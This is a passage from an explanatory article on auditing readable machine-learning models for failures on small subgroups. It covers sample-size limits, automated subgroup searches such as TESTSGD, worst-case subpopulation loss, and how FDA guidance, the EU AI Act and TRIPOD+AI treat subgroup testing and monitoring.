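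Larger groups give narrower ranges. The last column of this table assumes that the group makes up 4% of the population:

| Errors in the group | 95% range | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | 250 |
| 6 of 31 | 9% to 36% | 775 |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | 2,500 |
| 80 of 400 | 16% to 24% | 10,000 |

A group four times as large gives a range about half as wide. For the same reason, the error bands around an additive model's curves are generally wider where the data come from few people.

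A result of "no significant difference" can therefore mean very little. With 31 people, a standard test would fail to detect a true error rate of 20% more than half the time. Even a model that made no errors on those 31 people could have a true error rate of 11%. The problem is worse if the auditor measures how many sick patients the model misses, because only the sick members of the group count, and there may be five of them.

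This test also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it would have missed the asthma error in the pneumonia model.

### Searching for groups that nobody has named

An auditor can also have a program search for groups. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 20 groups defined by one condition, 180 by two and 960 by three, or 1,160 in all. If the model is equally accurate for everyone and the auditor tests each group at the usual 5% level, the tests will produce about 58 false discoveries, which are groups that appear to differ only by chance.

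One protection is to demand stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. The table shows how many errors among 100 people an auditor would need to conclude that a group's rate is above 10%, while keeping the chance of any false discovery below 5%:

| Groups tested | Errors needed among 100 people |
|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 16 |
| 10, chosen using other data | 19 |
| 1,160 | 24 |

The middle row suggests that it is better to search one half of the test data, pick the ten worst groups and test only those on the other half. The second half also gives a more accurate estimate of how badly the model does on each group. The worst of 1,160 groups usually looks worse than it is, because the search picks out groups whose results were poor partly by chance. Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each half, so a 4% group in 1,000 records would have only about 20 members in each.

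A readable model lets an auditor narrow the search for subgroup failures before looking at any outcomes. For example, if a rule list gives most people its default prediction, the groups among those people are obvious candidates for testing.

Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, automated a search for neural networks that works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses sensitive inputs, such as age, sex and race. The program divides each numerical input into ten equal ranges.
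2. It combines conditions on these inputs and keeps the combinations that at least 5% of the training records meet.
3. For each combination, it creates at least 1,000 artificial people who meet the conditions and 1,000 who do not, by slightly changing one other input in real records.
4. It compares how often the network makes a given prediction for the two sets, then ranks the combinations by the difference.

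On COMPAS, the program checked 1,590 combinations in about 15 minutes. The largest difference was for men aged 40 or over whose recorded race was Hispanic or "other". The network predicted a high risk of reoffending for 20.7% of them and 83.1% of everyone else.

This gap is a difference in predictions, which may or may not reflect a difference in errors. When Zhang and Wang retrained the network with extra artificial records to remove the gap, it fell from 62.4 to 4.2 percentage points, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the gap shrank because the network now predicted a high risk for 80.9% of these men. The study does not report accuracy for them separately, so the retraining may have made the predictions for them much worse.

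The minimum group size also affects what the search can find. In data on law students, the search with a 1% minimum identified Black men as the group treated most differently, with a gap of 16.3 points. At 5%, the program merged Black and Asian men and found a gap of 15.0. At 10%, the largest gap it could find was 1.0. Zhang and Wang think lawmakers should probably set the minimum.

Zhang and Wang's margins of error, at most five points for each combination, are too narrow for small groups. One of their datasets has 600 records, so a 5% group contains 30 real people. Making 1,000 slightly altered copies of those 30 adds little information about anyone else in the group. Zhang and Wang also don't describe any correction for the number of combinations tried.

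Images have no ready-made conditions to combine, so auditors use slice discovery instead. A typical program groups images for which a network computes similar lists of numbers, then measures the error rate in each group. Bissoto and colleagues' 2026 audit of chest X-rays, described in the first section, is an example.

A person then has to work out what the members of a cluster have in common, and sometimes finds nothing useful. The clusters may also partly reflect the network's own predictions, as they did in that audit. It is therefore safer to describe the cluster using the inputs alone, collect new cases that fit the description, and test the network on them.

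### The worst error in any group above a given size

Instead of testing groups one by one, an auditor can estimate the highest average loss in any subpopulation above a minimum size. Li and colleagues start with the expected loss among people who share the same attributes *Z*, which they write as *μ*(*Z*). The attributes might be age and race, or every input the model uses. For a minimum share *α* of the population, the worst-case loss is

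*W*(*α*) = the smallest value, over all cut-offs *η*, of *η* + average of max(*μ*(*Z*) − *η*, 0) ÷ *α*.

This equals the average loss in the worst-off share *α*. Suppose a model's error rate is 50% for 4% of people, 20% for another 16% and 5% for the remaining 80%. The overall rate is 9.2%. The worst-off 10% of people are the whole first group and enough of the second to make up the other 6%, so their average error rate is (4 × 50% + 6 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 32%. The formula gives the same answer when *η* is 20%, because 20% + (0.04 × 30%) ÷ 0.10 = 32%.

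An auditor can also start from the highest acceptable error and find the smallest *α* that meets it. If a hospital accepts an error of 30%, the smallest *α* here is 12%. This certifies that the model's average error is at most 30% in every subpopulation defined by *Z* that contains at least 12% of people, including combinations that nobody listed. It does not cover the 4% of people with an error rate of 50%, because that group is smaller than 12%.

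In practice, *μ*(*Z*) is unknown, since each person in the test data supplies only one loss. Li and colleagues estimate the worst case in four steps:

1. They divide the test data into parts and set one part aside.
2. On the rest, they train a second model to predict the first model's loss from *Z*.
3. In the part set aside, they average the predicted losses of the people expected to do worst, then correct this average using those people's actual losses.
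4. They repeat this with each part in turn and average the results.

The corrected estimate is roughly the actual average loss among the people the second model ranked worst. Because the ranking comes from different data, the estimate avoids much of the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst group and measuring its loss on the same records.

However, the second model may fail to find the people with the highest losses, which usually makes the estimate too low. Li and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals become accurate as the data grow, provided that the second model improves quickly enough, but an auditor with a few hundred records cannot rely on this. Li and colleagues' error bounds for limited data also grow in proportion to 1 ÷ *α*, so they are five times as wide for a 4% group as for a 20% group.

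One experiment suggests that estimates of worst-case loss can help identify the better network for later use when average loss does not. Li and colleagues compared four networks that recognise land use in satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from 2003 to 2013. A DenseNet network had the lowest average loss, but one based on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, had a much lower estimated worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based network was 56% accurate overall and 38% accurate in Africa, compared with 51% and 31% for the DenseNet. Only one of the four networks used CLIP, though, so the experiment provides just one example of the estimate's success.

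The choice of *Z* matters as much as the choice of *α*. If muscle mass determines who gets a misleading score, as in the liver formula, but *Z* contains only age and race, the estimate will combine people with low and normal muscle mass.

### Comparing the readable model with an unconstrained one

None of these tests identifies the cause of a high error rate. To measure how much the readable structure contributes, an auditor can train an unconstrained model, such as XGBoost, on the same data with the same goal. The important figure for each group is

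error of the readable model − error of the unconstrained model.

If this is 10 percentage points in one group and 1 point overall, the constraint probably costs that group more than most people.

Both models make predictions for the same people, so comparing them person by person is more precise than comparing their separate error rates. Suppose the readable model is wrong about 24 of 100 group members and the unconstrained model about 14, including 10 people both models get wrong. The separate 95% ranges for their error rates, about 17% to 33% and 9% to 22%, overlap. But the readable model alone is wrong about 14 people and the unconstrained model alone about 4. Based on these 18 disagreements, a 95% range for the difference in error rates is about 2 to 18 points, so the readable model is probably worse for this group.

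The auditor can then loosen one constraint at a time, for example by adding an interaction to an additive model or an item to a points score, and measure the group's error again. This would show which constraint caused the difference. Repeating the training on several random samples would help rule out a difference that appears in only one pair of models.

Li and colleagues used their worst-case estimate to make a similar comparison on 4,788 patients who took warfarin. Linear regression, which gives each input one weight, was already known to predict doses as accurately on average as more flexible models. They asked whether this was also true for the patients whose doses it predicted least accurately, and defined subpopulations using all the inputs. They suggest a minimum subpopulation share of 5% for these data because it matches the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

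Linear regression closely matched XGBoost and a random forest even on the worst 5%, where all the models had losses as much as six times their average. Linear regression's readable structure therefore does not seem to explain the high losses. The inputs may lack something that determines the right dose, or there may be too few similar patients to learn from.

The result is weaker evidence about any particular group, because the worst 5% may be different people for each model. Linear regression could do worse than the other model on one group and better on another, even if both had the same worst-case loss.

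A small difference also does not prove that a constraint is harmless. The unconstrained model may have failed to learn the group's pattern too, because it had too few examples or relied on a simpler feature. Both models would then do badly on the group, and the constraint might start to matter only with more data. A poorly tuned unconstrained model can also make the readable model look better than it is.

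### Groups missing from the test data

All four tests require members of the group in the test data. A group that makes up 0.1% of patients has more than a one in three chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. Other groups are systematically absent, such as children when the data come from a hospital that does not treat them. Testers cannot measure an absent group's error rate or find the group by searching the data, and a worst-case estimate covers only mixtures of the people who were tested.

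Reading a points score can help here, but an expert still has to judge whether its prediction makes sense for, say, a child. Auditors can also create artificial cases with known answers, as researchers did with the pictures of cyan cubes. When neither is possible, it may be safest to use the model only on the kinds of people it has been tested on.

### US recommendations for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies sell them. Its main advice on testing AI for subgroup failures is in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, January 2025). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

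In this draft guidance, the FDA recommends subgroup results but does not require them, and finalising the guidance unchanged would not make them mandatory. Companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA recommends that they plan how to analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, and by the user's skill where relevant, and that they decide in advance how to correct for multiple tests.

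The recommended sample sizes are less demanding. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup should test enough of its members to support the claim statistically. Otherwise, it should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from each subgroup. A subgroup of 31 people, with 6 errors among them, could meet that standard. If demographic data are missing, the company should explain why and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

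The FDA also suggests testing at sites that supplied no training data, and gives at least three geographically diverse American sites as an example. This makes it less likely that a group will be missing from the test data. A 2022 law requires plans for enrolling diverse participants in studies of certain devices, but these plans don't show how well a device works for each subgroup.

The guidance contains no exemption for readable models. The FDA bases the amount of testing on risk, although it notes that many of its recommendations may be especially relevant to neural networks. It lists the opacity of models as one reason differences between groups can be unexpected. Companies should describe a model's inputs, structure and parameters. This is easier for a points score than for a large network, but the score still needs the same kind of evidence that it works.

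There is little published evidence on devices already in use. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and Lunde describes the subgroup analyses in the available studies as limited. Companies may have tested the other devices and sent the results to the FDA without publishing them.

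### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which can include medical devices.

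As adopted in 2024, the Act covers data, transparency and accuracy in three articles:

- Article 10 requires training and test data that represent the intended population well enough, and an examination for possible biases.
- Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the system's output. "When appropriate", these must include its performance for specific groups.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.

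The technical file that providers must keep also has to cover the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. Some subgroup results will therefore be mandatory once the duties apply. But the Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample size, and it does not require providers to search for groups that nobody has named.

Lawmakers postponed the duties partly to give companies time to obtain technical standards, which were still being prepared in mid-2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The standards may settle some of the missing details.

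A company also needs data on ethnicity to compare error rates by ethnicity, and European privacy law protects that data strictly. The July amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but a company would still have to collect the data.

The Act classifies systems by their use, so a readable hiring model is in the same category as a black-box one. However, a recital excludes systems based only on rules that people wrote, so a checklist written by hand may fall outside the Act. A points score learned from records is probably still covered.

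A readable model may make the transparency duties easier to meet. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano argue in *Symbols and Neurons* that rules and other symbolic methods are especially well suited to this, although only a minority of the 273 studies they reviewed made an explicit link to policy or risk controls. Clear rules would help a company explain its decisions but would not satisfy the separate duties on data and accuracy.

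Good documentation doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, criticise existing governance standards for checking whether a company has risk-management processes but not whether its system's decisions are correct. They propose formal rules that an auditor can verify. These rules would help only where people can write down the right answer, as with the radiotherapy networks.

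### The TRIPOD+AI reporting standard

TRIPOD+AI, released in 2024, is a separate checklist for researchers who publish models that predict a patient's current condition or future outcome. It covers both the development and testing of these models. Its items include performance estimates with confidence intervals, both overall and for key subgroups, and any steps the researchers took to make the model fair.

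TRIPOD+AI has no legal force, so subgroup results are mandatory only where a journal or funder enforces the checklist. It also covers only what researchers report, so a study can follow every item and still describe a model that fails a group. Researchers decide which subgroups are key, so a group nobody thought of can be missed.

The same checklist applies to regression and machine learning, so its requirements are no looser for a readable model. Researchers should provide enough detail for others to make predictions with the model. For a points score, a table in the article can provide this detail, and other hospitals can then test the score on their own patients.

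### Monitoring after release

Because test data may lack a group that later uses the model, some failures will appear only after release. The FDA recommends that companies watch for changes in accuracy, patient demographics, disease rates, input data and users' behaviour. Devices cleared because they resemble an existing one generally don't need a monitoring plan, but the agency can require one for new types of device and for those that need full approval. With or without a plan, companies must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

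The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. TRIPOD+AI does not require this because it applies to published studies.

Monitoring only the average could again hide failures on subgroups, so a company has to keep separate figures for each group. Data on small groups accumulate slowly. A clinic that sees 200 patients a month would see about eight from a group that makes up 4% of patients, and would need about a year to reach 100. Pooling records from several hospitals would be faster, if they record the inputs in the same way.

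Some outcomes also never appear in the data. A lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it cannot count how many good borrowers in a small group its score wrongly rejected. Similarly, a hospital patient whom a model rates as high risk may survive because of the extra care, which makes the prediction look wrong even if it was right.

When monitoring finds a failure, the company has to change the model and test it again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a company describes future changes, and how it will test them, before it sells the device. Even if the change affects only one line of a readable model, the company should remeasure the errors for every group, because the new line may also apply to people for whom the old one worked.
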